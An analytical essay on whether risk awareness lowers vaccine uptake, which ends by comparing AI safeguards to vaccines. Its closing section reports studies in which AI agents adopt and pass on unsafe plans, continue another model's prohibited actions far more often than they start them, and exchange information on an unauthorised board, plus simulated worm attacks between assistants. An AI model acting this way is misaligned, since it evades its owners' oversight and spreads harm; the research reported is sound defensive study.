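The difference in infections comes mainly from the delay; the difference in uptake is too small to explain it. At the start, the population figure is 0.5%, which gives people little reason to vaccinate, but someone with one ill contact out of ten sees a figure of 10%. By the time the population figure is high enough to alarm people, the disease has already reached many people the vaccine could have protected. Information about contacts probably also helps by directing the vaccine to people with an infected contact, where it is most likely to interrupt the spread.

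Sharma and colleagues then varied how contagious the disease was (its R0). Population-wide information led to more infections than information about contacts at every R0 they tried. It led to less vaccination at low and high values of R0, but more in an intermediate range. Even in that range more people fell ill, because the extra vaccinations came too late.

When R0 was close to 1, uptake among people who relied on their contacts was either high or low, depending on the run. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to a close race between vaccination and infection for each susceptible person.

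They conclude that health authorities should report outbreaks accurately and locally, especially early on. They also note that the media usually report an outbreak only once there are many cases, which resembles the slower of their two scenarios. But people in this model cannot take precautions other than vaccination. A real person with a sick neighbour might wear a mask as well as consider the vaccine, and the model cannot show which response would be stronger. It also compares two kinds of information, so it does not contradict Li and colleagues' finding that more information can lower uptake.

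### Warnings about the vaccine

Some publicity is about the risks of the protection itself. A report of side effects, for example, raises r, which lowers uptake in the basic game. Liu and Wu (2022) added a feedback in *Co-evolution of Vaccination Behavior and Perceived Vaccination Risk*. They assumed that people think a popular vaccine is safe and an unpopular one is risky, so uptake and fear of the vaccine affect each other.

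In the main example, R0 is 3.5 and an infection lowers a person's payoff by 10. Vaccination lowers it by 1 when people trust the vaccine fully and by 3 when they fear it most, so r lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Each unvaccinated person influences opinion twice as much as a vaccinated person. Fear therefore fades if more than two-thirds of people vaccinate, and grows if fewer do.

Bauch and Earn's formula gives an uptake of 68.3% when r is 0.1 and 59.2% when r is 0.3. Both outcomes are stable, because people who trust the vaccine go on trusting it when uptake is above two-thirds, and people who fear it go on fearing it when uptake is below that. By the same formula, about 3% of the population ever catch the disease in the first case and 12% in the second, although uptake differs by only nine points. Neither outcome reaches the herd immunity threshold of 71.4%.

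Liu and Wu compare this to a stag hunt. In that game, hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, while anyone can catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best to hunt the stag if the others do, and the hare if they don't, so a group can settle on either. Vaccination here is partly a strategic complement because, although other people's vaccinations lower my risk of infection, they also make the vaccine seem safer.

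A brief scare could therefore lower uptake permanently if it pushed the population across the line between the two outcomes, because fear and low uptake would then sustain each other even after everyone had forgotten the original report. How likely this is depends on how much more influence the unvaccinated have than the vaccinated, which Liu and Wu call side-effect bias. In another of their examples, 95% of possible starting points led to the high-uptake outcome when the unvaccinated had 5% more influence, but only 17% did when the unvaccinated had 80% more.

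Liu and Wu describe their model as a toy and acknowledge that side-effect bias is hard to measure. The two outcomes exist only for moderately contagious diseases, with an R0 between about 3.3 and 4.3 in the main example, and only if epidemics run their course much faster than opinions change. When behaviour, opinion and disease all changed at similar speeds, fear of the vaccine rose to its maximum from both of the starting points they tried, and uptake rose and fell with repeated outbreaks. In the simulations, reducing side-effect bias once infections passed 0.1% of the population raised uptake. Liu and Wu suggest doing this by publicising good outcomes among vaccinated people.

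A few people who firmly believe a vaccine is riskier than others think may be enough to make uptake fragile. *Social Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Driven by Vaccine Effectiveness and Beliefs* (Fu, Zhuo and Chen, 2025), which the vaccine maker Merck partly funded, simulated 2,500 people on a grid with a vaccine that was 80% effective. Uptake collapsed when the vaccine's cost passed a certain level and recovered only after the cost had fallen well below that level, an effect known as hysteresis. The researchers then gave 50 people (2%) a permanent belief that the vaccine was riskier than others thought. This more than halved the costs at which uptake collapsed and recovered, because people without the belief copied neighbours who had refused the vaccine.

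Vaccine-averse beliefs did much less harm when they could change, even if half the population held them at the start. People copied each other's beliefs as well as their choices, and the averse beliefs mostly died out, remaining in at most about 6% of the population under the worst conditions.

Hysteresis also means that, after a scare, a warning about the disease that lowers r a little may do nothing, while a slightly stronger one could bring most people back to vaccinating. Other models show similarly abrupt changes. *Opinion-Driven Vaccination and Epidemic Dynamics on Heterogeneous Networks* (2026), in which a person's opinion sets their chance of vaccinating, cites earlier work by Pires and colleagues where opinion-driven vaccination caused sudden jumps in the level of infection.

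### Misjudged probabilities

Even people who know the true risk may not treat it as the formula assumes. Experiments in psychology and behavioural economics have found that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. *Game-Theoretic Vaccination Against Networked SIS Epidemics and Impacts of Human Decision-Making* (Hota and Sundaram, 2017) adds this tendency to a vaccination game on a network and proves that it raises uptake when the vaccine is cheap and lowers it when the vaccine is expensive, whatever the pattern of contacts.

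The reason is that people stop vaccinating when the risk as they perceive it equals r. If r is low, this happens at a low risk, which people exaggerate, so they continue to vaccinate until the true risk is even lower. If r is high, they underrate the risk and stop too soon. In their simulations, Hota and Sundaram used a standard formula for the perceived risk:

perceived risk = exp(−(−ln(true risk))^α)

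When α is 1, people perceive risks correctly, and lower values mean more distortion. Perceived and true risk are equal at about 37% for any α, so the effect on uptake reverses when r is about 37%.

If α is 0.5 in the earlier example, this formula makes a true risk of 15% feel like 25%, so with an r of 0.25 uptake is 76.6%, compared with 73.3% if people judged the risk correctly. With an r of 0.5, uptake is 47.6% instead of 60%, and with an r of 0.7 it is zero instead of 33.3%.

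Distortion also changes how much a warning can raise uptake. When r is 0.25, people accept a true risk of only 15%, so precautions that cut transmission by 15% are enough to rule out any rise in uptake, compared with 25% without distortion. When r is 0.5, the required cut rises from 50% to 62%. A warning therefore has less room to raise uptake of a cheap vaccine, because people already overreact to the small remaining risk, and more room if the vaccine is expensive.

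### Which assumptions decide the direction

All these results, including those in the table, depend on people acting on what they know or believe. Proverbio, Tessarin and Giordano (2025), in *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling*, note that most models assume a simple proportional link between awareness and behaviour. They found little support for such a link in Italian survey data on mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic.

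| Assumption | Effect of awareness on vaccine uptake | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People take precautions, and the perceived costs of vaccine and infection stay fixed | Lowers it or leaves it unchanged | Li and colleagues |
| Infection seems worse, and people decide only about the vaccine | Raises it | Kumar and colleagues |
| Infection seems worse, and people also take precautions | Raises it only if (1 − k)(1 − r′) > 1 − r | Worked example |
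| People can vaccinate during an outbreak and watch their own contacts | Brings it forward, and usually raises it, compared with population-wide information | Sharma and colleagues |
| The warning concerns the vaccine, and people judge its safety by its popularity | Lowers it, perhaps permanently | Liu and Wu |

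## Do real people vaccinate less when they learn about risk?

Researchers have measured how people respond to three kinds of information: that a disease is present, that many others have vaccinated, and that vaccination also protects other people. Only the news that many others have vaccinated gives people a direct reason to free-ride, because it implies that an unvaccinated person is already fairly safe. News of an outbreak implies that an unvaccinated person is at risk. Learning that vaccination protects others gives people who care about them an extra reason to vaccinate, though some may also realise that other people's vaccinations could protect them without their getting vaccinated.

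### News of an outbreak

*Does Disease Cause Vaccination?* (Oster, 2016) is the most detailed study of how outbreaks affect vaccination. It combined county records of whooping cough in 12 US states with records of which children had the vaccine when they started kindergarten, and compared each county with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected every county. In the year after a large outbreak, the share of new pupils with the vaccine was 1.2 percentage points higher. About 4% of children had lacked the vaccine, so this cut the unvaccinated share by 28%. Children normally have several doses by that age, so the rise must have come from families catching up on missed doses.

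Several checks suggest that the outbreaks caused the rise. Vaccination was no higher in the year before an outbreak, and outbreaks of whooping cough did not increase vaccination against measles. During outbreaks, people searched Google more for the disease and its vaccine but no more for vaccine injuries or autism, so they were hearing about the disease without becoming noticeably more worried about the vaccine.

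Oster also surveyed health departments about how they handle outbreaks. In states where counties run their own response, large outbreaks raised vaccination more in counties that had a plan for notifying the media. Outbreaks also raised vaccination more in the four states that coordinate their response centrally than in the other eight, where only very large outbreaks had much effect. She calls this evidence suggestive, since it covers few states and 137 counties, and counties with a media plan may differ in other ways. But it comes closest to separating the effect of awareness from that of the disease itself, and it links more publicity to more vaccination.

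Whooping cough outbreaks also lead some parents to vaccinate their babies on time. *The Effects of Perceived Disease Risk and Access Costs on Infant Immunization* (Schaller, Schulkind and Shapiro, 2017) used a national survey that gives each child's exact dates of birth and vaccination. American babies should have their first whooping cough vaccine at two months, and the researchers counted it as on time up to 75 days after birth. A major outbreak in the state during pregnancy or the first two months of life raised the share vaccinated on time by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points. That is 4% to 6% of the babies who would otherwise have had the vaccine late or not at all.

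Almost all of this response came from disadvantaged families. Among families below the poverty line, on-time vaccination rose by at least 3 points, but the researchers found no effect among better-off families, white families or those with a college-educated mother. Outbreaks of whooping cough also raised vaccination against polio and another disease, Hib, nearly as much. These outbreaks don't increase the risk of polio, but babies can get all these vaccines at the same visit. Schaller and her colleagues infer that getting to a clinic is a large part of the burden of vaccinating for these families, and that getting more vaccines at the same visit adds little to that burden.

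In some of the same groups, fewer children then got their 12-to-15-month vaccines on time. Uptake rose for some vaccines and fell for others, but they prevent different diseases, so this is not the substitution that the epidemic models describe.

Vaccination rose more during the 2025 measles outbreaks. Stanislawski, Romero and colleagues (2026) report in *Measles Outbreak* that New Mexico gave 55% more doses of measles vaccine between January and late September 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Doses for adults nearly quadrupled, while doses for children rose by 18%. But the state also ran 60 mobile clinics and a telephone helpline, so easier access may explain the increase as much as alarm does. Statewide coverage hardly changed, because a year's doses are few compared with the whole population.

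In Texas, the share of infants who had the measles vaccine early, at 6 to 11 months, rose from under 1% to 20%, according to the health-data company Truveta. CIDRAP's *Texas measles outbreak may have spurred parents to vaccinate infants* reports that the rise began before federal health officials recommended early doses. At least some parents were therefore reacting to the outbreak rather than to that advice. Many of these infants would probably have had the vaccine a few months later anyway.

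General warnings about a disease have a much weaker record of increasing vaccination than news of an outbreak. Oster describes a randomised trial by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which parents read about the dangers of vaccine-preventable diseases, saw pictures of sick children or read a dramatic story about an infant in danger. None of these messages made parents more willing to vaccinate, and the story increased their fear of side effects. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 studies, found that frightening messages generally raise perceived risk and improve attitudes to vaccination, but that results vary a lot between studies. Another review, *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal* (2018), concluded that there were too few good trials.

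### Are parents forecasting the risk?

Parents might sensibly vaccinate after an outbreak if more disease one year meant more the next, so Oster tested whether it did. Within a county, more whooping cough cases in one year did not generally predict more in the following two. If anything, they predicted slightly fewer, because whooping cough comes in cycles. A large outbreak did predict some additional cases the next year, but far fewer than in the outbreak itself.

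The size of the response is also hard to explain as the result of a forecast. About five cases in a county raised vaccination by roughly 0.4 percentage points, and thirty times as many cases (about 150) raised it by only three times as much (1.2 points).

Oster's explanation is that some people treat the risk as zero until they hear of a case, and only then weigh the disease against the vaccine. This would also explain why campaigns about vaccine safety often change parents' beliefs without changing what they do, because someone who sees no danger in the disease has no reason to accept even a trivial drawback to the vaccine. The published version of her study, *Does disease cause vaccination?* (2018), concludes that a model of "myopic and irrational" individuals fits the facts best.

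That may be too harsh. Oster's figures are annual, so they don't show whether parents vaccinated during an outbreak, when the danger was real, or after it had passed. But in either case parents were responding to disease they could see rather than calculating a lifetime risk, much as in Bauch's 2005 model of copying.

### How long the response lasts

Oster found that searches for whooping cough and its vaccine returned to normal within a month or two. The effect on vaccination was strongest when the outbreak came in the year before a child started school, and much smaller for earlier outbreaks. This may be partly because parents must vaccinate their child or obtain an exemption when school starts, so a recent outbreak can influence that decision. *Risk of disease and willingness to vaccinate in the United States* (2020) cites similar findings from a California measles outbreak of 1988 to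 1990. Vaccination rose most where media coverage was heaviest, and the response weakened with time and distance.

A brief response still leaves more children vaccinated, but it does little for children born after the alarm has passed. *Measles Vaccination Coverage After a Postelimination Outbreak* (Martoma, Martoma and Majumder, 2025) looked for a lasting change in vaccination at a large network of children's clinics in Ohio after the state's 2022 outbreak of 90 measles cases. The share of children who had received their first dose on time was 53.6% both when the outbreak began and 20 months later. The share with a timely second dose rose from 57.9% to 60.2%.

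The flat figure for first doses is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers every child in the network from 16 months to 14 years old, and most of them had passed the age for a timely first dose long before the outbreak. If the children's ages were evenly spread, only about an eighth of those counted at the end could have reached 16 months since the outbreak began. A rise of four percentage points among them would have raised the overall figure by only half a point. The study makes a large and lasting improvement unlikely, but it could easily have missed one of the size Oster found.

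### News that others have vaccinated

The clearest evidence of free-riding comes from a laboratory game in *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions* (Ibuka, Li and colleagues, 2014), which 269 American students played for 24 rounds in groups of eight to ten. In each round, players chose whether to buy a vaccine that halved their risk of an imaginary influenza. They lost points for buying the vaccine and more points for falling ill, and their remaining points became real money at the end, up to ten dollars. A table showed them how the risk of infection fell as more of the group vaccinated, and after each round they learned how many had done so.

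As the share of other players who had vaccinated in the previous round rose from 0% to 100%, a player's own chance of vaccinating fell by 19 percentage points. This free-riding appeared whether the vaccine was cheap or expensive and whether the disease was mild or severe. Players had money at stake, but they were not deciding whether to take a real vaccine.

Players would have reacted far more strongly to how many others had vaccinated if they had calculated as people do in Bauch and Earn's game. In the rounds with a less contagious disease, an unvaccinated player's risk was 80% if nobody vaccinated, 5% if 30% of the group did, and zero if half did. The payoffs imply that the vaccine was worth at least its price to every player if nobody else took it, but to no player once 30% had. Yet the predicted chance of vaccinating fell only from 42% after a round in which nobody had vaccinated to 29%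 after one in which everybody had. Some players may have expected the others to change their minds, but that is unlikely to explain such a small response.

Players also gave weight to disease they had encountered, as people did in Oster's counties. Each time players caught the disease, they became about 7 percentage points more likely to vaccinate in later rounds, even though an earlier infection had no effect on the chance of a later one.

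Outside the laboratory, news of high coverage often has the opposite effect. In *Bandwagoning, free‐riding and heterogeneity in influenza vaccine decisions*, Galizzi, Lau and colleagues (2022) asked 1,365 adults in the UK how likely they were to have a flu vaccine, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most first read a message asking them to imagine that a certain percentage of the people they spent time with normally had the vaccine. The control group, which saw no message, averaged 41. The table shows how much higher the other groups' answers were, before and after adjusting for differences in age, past vaccination, attitudes and other characteristics.

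| Coverage stated in the message | Increase in intention (points) | Increase after adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 65% | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| 75% | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| 85% | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.6 |

Only the increases at 65% and above are statistically significant. Galizzi and colleagues call the rise bandwagoning, meaning that people do what they believe most others do. They suggest that free-riding begins to offset it once coverage passes 75%. The evidence is good for bandwagoning but slight for free-riding, because the drop from 12.1 to 9.1 points is within the margin of error and disappears after adjustment. The remaining plateau could mean that 75% is enough to convince people that vaccinating is normal.

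The researchers measured whether people intended to get vaccinated but did not check whether they later did. To get closer to behaviour, they also recorded how many people opened a map of nearby pharmacies offering the vaccine (24%) and how many downloaded a calendar reminder (10%).

Differences in design probably explain the two experiments' results. Ibuka's players had a table showing how other people's choices lowered their own risk, and they played for money, with no social approval to gain. The British participants read about people they knew, with no explanation of what high coverage meant for their own risk. People seem to free-ride only if they notice that other people's protection makes them safer, and most coverage messages don't include this information. In the models' terms, vaccination was a strategic substitute in the laboratory game but looked more like a complement in the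 UK.

Further experiments support bandwagoning. *Communicating Vaccination Coverage* (Lazić, 2025) found that people who read that 80% to 90% of a country had vaccinated were more willing to get vaccinated than people who read a low figure or none. Across 1,076 participants, the difference was 0.21 standard deviations (Hedges' g), which is small by the usual convention.

When Lazić asked 217 people for their reasons, few of those who declined the vaccine endorsed free-riding as a reason. They more often said that their personal risk was low or that vaccination was unnecessary. This suggests that deliberate free-riding is uncommon. Some may still be free-riding in the sense used in the models, since a person can decline because the risk is low without considering that other people's vaccinations lowered it.

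### Learning that vaccination protects others

In *Inviting free-riders or appealing to prosocial behavior?* (2013), Betsch and colleagues ran an online experiment with 342 people to compare two explanations of herd immunity. Intentions to vaccinate fell when the message stressed how other people's immunity protects the reader. Stressing the benefit to others reduced this free-riding, and it raised intentions when getting the vaccine took little effort.

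Later research suggests that explaining herd immunity usually helps. *Emphasising herd immunity in vaccine advocacy* (2025), a meta-analysis, combines the results of 43 studies with 101,720 participants. Explaining herd immunity increased motivation to vaccinate by an average of 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.17), which would be about 4 points on the 100-point scale of the UK flu experiment. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations when simulations or virtual reality let people see or experience how immunity spreads protection.

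About 92% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies, not chance, so some messages may do nothing or even backfire, although the average effect is small and positive. Betsch and colleagues' result may therefore still be right, but it probably applies to messages that stress how well other people's vaccinations protect someone who goes without. Campaigns rarely have a reason to present herd immunity that way.

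The meta-analysis also measured motivation, not vaccination, and one can change without the other. Oster cites a small trial in which a video improved hesitant parents' attitudes but had no effect on whether their infants got the vaccines.

### Which parts of the model hold up

In the models, awareness lowers vaccination because people take precautions, feel safer and skip the vaccine. The evidence best supports a more general claim, that people want a vaccine less when their risk seems lower. Outbreaks raise vaccination, and players in Ibuka's experiment vaccinated less when others had reduced the danger. But they responded much less than the payoffs warranted. If people respond as weakly to their own precautions, uptake would fall by less than the models predict.

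The claim that taking precautions leads people to vaccinate less is weakly supported, because none of the studies here measured it. Ibuka's players could only choose whether to vaccinate, and the outbreak studies did not record who wore masks or kept children at home. Someone worried enough to wear a mask may also be more likely to vaccinate than a neighbour who ignores the news, even if the mask makes the vaccine slightly less valuable to them.

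The outbreak studies also suggest that hearing of cases, besides prompting precautions, makes the disease feel like a real threat to people who had given it little thought. The models that predict lower uptake leave out this second effect.

These studies do, however, measure the overall effect of an outbreak, including any precautions people took. Parents in the counties Oster studied could keep their children away from others, and vaccination still rose. If some parents took precautions instead of vaccinating, a larger number vaccinated because the outbreak had alarmed them.

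This conclusion may not extend to every disease. Whooping cough and measles are an easy test, because a child who attends school has few precautions that could replace the vaccine, and most parents see little downside to vaccinating. A harder test would be adults deciding whether to get a flu vaccine while masks are common, the kind of choice that Andrews and Bauch simulated. The outbreak studies also follow people for a year or two at most, while the models mostly compare uptake after many seasons.

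None of the studies here tests whether awareness leads people to take precautions and therefore vaccinate less. Researchers could test this by warning a random half of participants about a disease, offering masks to half of each group, and recording who vaccinates. If the warning raised vaccination less among people offered masks, masks would be partly substituting for the vaccine. The result would match Li and colleagues' model only if the warning lowered vaccination outright.

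## Which AI safeguards resemble a vaccine, and which do not?

Warnings could weaken an AI safeguard in the way that awareness weakens vaccination only if the safeguard works enough like a vaccine. In models such as that of Zhang and colleagues, where people choose between a vaccine, cheaper precautions and doing nothing, the epidemic result needs five conditions:

1. The safeguard costs its adopter something, in money, time or convenience.
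2. It lowers other people's risk as well as the adopter's.
3. Other people's adoption weakens one's own reason to adopt.
4. Warnings also prompt cheaper precautions, and these lower the hazard.
5. People see harm fall and then choose again.

Uptake starts to fall when people choose easier precautions instead, and this can leave everyone worse off because the safeguard also protects others. If it protected only its adopter, someone who switched to an easier precaution would bear the whole consequence, and would be better off as long as they had judged the risk correctly.

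Repeated choice matters because people learn from how the last season went, and may copy a neighbour whose cheap precautions happened to work.

The table applies the conditions to six AI safeguards. An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Patching means installing updates that repair security flaws, and misuse filters block requests for help with harmful acts such as cyberattacks. The entries are judgements about how each safeguard works, not measurements.

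| Safeguard | Costs the adopter? | Lowers others' risk? | Others' adoption weakens the reason? | Warnings prompt cheaper precautions? | People see harm fall and choose again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a chatbot's answers | Yes, time | Little | No | Yes, such as asking only about minor matters | Partly, since many errors go unnoticed |
| Parental controls | Yes, effort and arguments | Little | No | Yes, such as a talk with the child | Partly, since children may hide harm |
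| Limits on what an AI agent may do | Yes, a less useful agent | Yes, if agents exchange messages or files | Sometimes | Yes, such as telling the agent to be careful | Partly |
| Prompt software patching | Yes, interruptions | Yes, on connected systems | Sometimes | Yes, such as avoiding suspicious links | Partly |
| A developer's misuse filters | Yes, running costs and lost customers | Yes | Mostly no | Yes, such as stricter terms of use | Partly |
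| A developer's pre-release safety testing | Yes, staff and delay | Yes | Yes for shared methods, mostly no for testing one's own model | Yes, such as a warning label | Rarely, for the worst harms |

Every safeguard here takes some money or effort, and a warning about the risk it addresses could lead people to choose an easier substitute. The safeguards differ mainly in what they do for other people.

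### Protection that stays in the household

Someone who checks a chatbot's answer against a reliable source protects themselves and perhaps anyone who relies on their work. Other users' checks don't make the chatbot more accurate for them, so there is little to free-ride on. There are small exceptions. Two colleagues reviewing the same document may each leave the checking to the other, and users who report errors may lead the developer to fix them.

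Parental controls are similar. Other families' controls do little to protect my child, except when my child borrows a friend's phone. Their limits may even strengthen my reason to set my own, because a rule is easier to keep when the child's friends have the same one.

A warning could still reduce checking, because people who hear that chatbots invent facts might stop asking about anything important, or might read every answer with vague suspicion instead of looking up the source. But unlike in an epidemic, other people's precautions don't reduce checking further. A user who stops checking because they now ask only trivial questions loses nothing by it. Vague suspicion is dangerous because it feels like protection but catches few errors. Users who rely on it misjudge how well it protects them, and that mistake doesn't depend on free-riding.

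### Total effort, the weakest member and the best one

The other four safeguards do protect other people, which makes them partly a public good, meaning a benefit people enjoy whether or not they helped provide it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies that idea to AI and draws lessons from global health, climate change and nuclear safety. How much free-riding to expect depends on how people's separate efforts combine.

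Economists had traditionally assumed that individual efforts add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out two other possibilities, in which the smallest or the largest effort decides the outcome. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), applied all three to computer systems and illustrated them with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the total work of its builders, or on its lowest point. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest may matter.

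An example with invented figures shows the difference. Three companies share a system that has a 60% chance of failing if nobody looks after it. One unit of effort cuts that chance to 30%, two to 15% and three to 8%, and further effort doesn't lower it. A failure costs each company 100, and each unit of effort costs the company that makes it 20.

If protection depends on total effort, a company that makes the first unit of effort saves itself 30, so one company will make it. The other two will free-ride, because adding a second unit would save a company only 15. But the second unit would save the three companies 45 in total, and a third would save them 21, so both would be worth having.

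If protection depends on the company that makes the least effort, one unit of effort from every company cuts the risk to 30%. A company that stopped would raise its own risk back to 60%, so none can free-ride. But a company that starts alone doesn't lower the risk, so the group can also get stuck with no company making any effort.

| What decides the outcome | What self-interested companies do | Chance of failure | Best for the group | Chance of failure |
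|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | One makes 1 unit, two make none | 30% | 3 units in total | 8% |
| Weakest member | Each makes 1 unit, or nobody does anything | 30% or 60% | 1 unit each | 30% |
| Best member | One makes 1 unit, two make none | 30% | One makes 3 units | 8% |

Vaccination is closest to total effort, because each vaccination up to the herd immunity threshold counts equally, whoever has it.

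Hirshleifer showed that people provide much closer to the right amount when the outcome depends on the weakest member's effort than when it depends on total effort, and fall further short when it depends on the best member's effort. In the example, as in Varian's model, the shortfall is the same for total effort and the best member, because every unit of effort costs the same and one company ends up doing all the work in both cases. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran laboratory experiments that confirmed the order Hirshleifer had predicted, with the least free-riding when the outcome depended on the weakest member and the most when it depended on the best.

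Suppose that, in the same example, a warning leads all three companies to take free precautions that cut the chance of failure by 40%, whatever effort they make. The first unit of effort now saves a company only 18, which is less than it costs. No company makes the effort, and the system fails 36% of the time instead of 30%. As in the epidemic models, only precautions of intermediate strength make failure more likely. If they cut the risk by less than a third, the effort is still worthwhile, and if they cut it by more than half, the system fails less than 30% of the time even without the effort.

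Who loses when companies stop paying for a safeguard depends on how their efforts combine. If safety depends on total effort, the company that had been paying gains, because its expected cost falls from 50 to 36, while the cost to each of the two free-riders rises from 30 to 36. If safety depends on the weakest member's effort and all three had been paying, all three gain. Uptake of a safeguard can therefore collapse after a warning without making any of its former users worse off, although outsiders who suffer from the failures would still be worse off.

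### When other people's carelessness is discouraging

Some safeguards stop only threats that originate with whoever adopts them. Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2002) uses airline baggage as its main example. An airline can inspect the bags its own passengers check in, but usually has no time to inspect bags transferred from other airlines. In 1988 terrorists in Malta checked in a bag containing a bomb, which travelled through Frankfurt to London and was transferred there to Pan Am flight 103. Neither Frankfurt nor London inspected the bag, and the plane exploded over Lockerbie.

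In their example with two airlines, an airline that doesn't inspect bags has a 20% chance of losing its own plane to a bomb it loaded, and a 10% chance of passing on a bomb that destroys the other airline's plane. A lost plane costs 1,000 and inspections cost 185. The table gives an airline's expected cost.

| | The other airline inspects | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 185 | 285 |
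| Do not inspect | 200 | 280 |

Each airline does best to do what the other does. Inspections are worth 200 to an airline if the other one inspects, but only 180 if it doesn't, because a transferred bomb might destroy the plane anyway. If neither inspects, neither wants to start alone, although both would save 95 by starting together. If a regulator made one airline inspect, the other would follow voluntarily, which economists call tipping.

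This is the reverse of the vaccination game, where other people's carelessness gives me more reason to protect myself. On a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others, other people's carelessness can greatly reduce my incentive to protect my own machine. With the same figures, Kunreuther and Heal's formula gives protecting a computer a value of 180 if one other machine is unprotected, 77 if nine are, and about 1 if 49 are.

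Whether a safeguard resembles a vaccine depends on what it blocks. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, a more general paper with the same main title, contrast partial protection with the complete protection of a perfect vaccine. An airline that inspects transferred bags as well as its own, as El Al does, has complete protection. With the figures above, that protection would be worth 280 if the other airline did nothing and 200 if it inspected. At a price of 240, exactly one airline would pay and the other would free-ride. The paper puts investments in knowledge, such as research, in a separate class, where a firm that can learn from others' discoveries has less reason to pay for its own.

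Every AI safeguard is imperfect, but that may not make them all behave like baggage checks. *The Vaccination Game* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2005) showed that vaccinations may switch from substitutes to complements if the vaccine sometimes fails. A small imperfection may not be enough, though. Suppose the airlines' inspections catch every bomb among their own bags and some of the transferred ones. The inspections are complements only if they catch less than 20% of the transferred bombs, and substitutes if they catch more.

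The loss must also be one that can happen only once. If two bombs did twice the damage of one, inspecting one's own bags would be worth 200 whatever the other airline did. For AI, other people's carelessness therefore discourages safeguards most when people fear a single disaster that would hurt everybody. The size of the effect depends on how likely the others are to cause the disaster anyway. In the airline example that chance is 10%, so inspections lose 10% of their value.

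### Which form fits which safeguard

Whether patching resembles a vaccine depends on how an attack spreads. A patch gives a machine nearly complete protection against one flaw, so if a malicious program spreads through that flaw, each patched machine closes a route to the others, much as a vaccinated person does. But if an intruder who enters one machine on an office network can reach the rest by other means, patching one machine is less useful when the others are unpatched.

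Some limits on AI agents resemble a vaccine more than others. A spending cap mainly protects the owner's money, whatever other owners do. A rule that stops an agent from acting on instructions in other people's messages is more like a vaccine, because it protects the agent from others and stops it from passing the instructions on.

Misuse filters are closer to the weakest-member case. A determined criminal refused by one developer can try another, so the risk depends on the least protected model that is good enough for the purpose. One developer's filters therefore prevent more harm if the other developers have filters too. A developer's filters may also send misusers to its rivals. Kunreuther and Heal describe the same effect with burglar alarms, where a visible alarm sends the burglar elsewhere, which raises the risk to the neighbours and gives them more reason to buy alarms. Both effects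 make filters complements. Against casual misusers, who give up after one refusal, each developer's filters work about equally well whatever the others do.

When a developer tests its own model for dangerous abilities before release, it checks only that model and can do nothing about its rivals' models. Anthropic reasoned in this way when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company's main justification was that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

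Once one developer publishes a good method for testing models for a dangerous ability, others can use it without paying for the research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI risks, asserts that actors have incentives to free-ride on others' safety investments. This claim fits shared research much better than it fits the testing of a particular model.

People also use "free-riding" more loosely, for any case in which a company does too little because others share the benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a classic free-rider problem among self-interested AI developers, who would all suffer if a disaster at one firm destroyed public trust. Each firm may invest too little in safety because most of the benefit goes to its rivals. But a firm's own testing does not become less worthwhile when rivals test more. If anything, it becomes more worthwhile, because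 rivals are then less likely to destroy the trust it protects. A warning that made some firms more careful would therefore not make others less careful through this mechanism.

### Attacks that spread between AI agents

The comparison with disease is closest where AI agents can pass harmful instructions or behaviour to each other. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent study, models this as an epidemic. An agent receives an unsafe plan through a message or shared file, acts on it, and passes it on until the agent corrects itself or somebody isolates it. If all agents are alike, R0 is the number of other agents that one affected agent passes the plan to, multiplied by the chance that each adopts it.

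In tests of the adoption step on 20 simulated tasks, agents took a prohibited action in 0 to 5% of normal tasks, depending on the AI system. When they inherited a task that another model had already begun in a prohibited way, they did so in 40 to 95% of cases. That was 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when they were directly asked to do the same harmful thing. An agent that rarely starts misbehaving may therefore still readily continue another model's misbehaviour.

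Agents also need a way to reach each other. In a public tool for running coding agents, Wu and colleagues found that data could pass between seemingly separate environments, and that cutting off the receiving environment's network stopped this. They did not observe an unsafe plan spread by itself through a population, and they did not estimate R0 for any real system. They cite an investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which about 700 agents took part and exchanged information on an unauthorised message board. It is still unclear how the agents first found the board, so the incident is only suggestive evidence of an epidemic.

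Simulations of deliberate attacks show wider spread. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an attack reached 60 to 80% of separately owned assistants in the larger simulations. *AgentWorm* (2026) gives reproduction numbers of 2.0 to 4.2, similar to or somewhat above those of influenza. These numbers are based on an assumed five active contacts per agent and count only the spread in one round of contact. Total spread is much higher if owners seldom clean up their agents.

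Protection can spread too. In the simulations in *Cowpox* (2025), defenders who controlled about 3% of the agents helped more than 95% of infected agents recover. About 90% of agents still caught the attack at some point, so the protected few mainly helped others to recover. Owners who had done nothing still benefited from other people's safeguards, which is a requirement for free-riding.

Safeguards for agents also have drawbacks. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which defences that slowed the spread of malicious instructions made agents worse at working together. An owner might well prefer an unrestricted agent if most other owners had restricted theirs.

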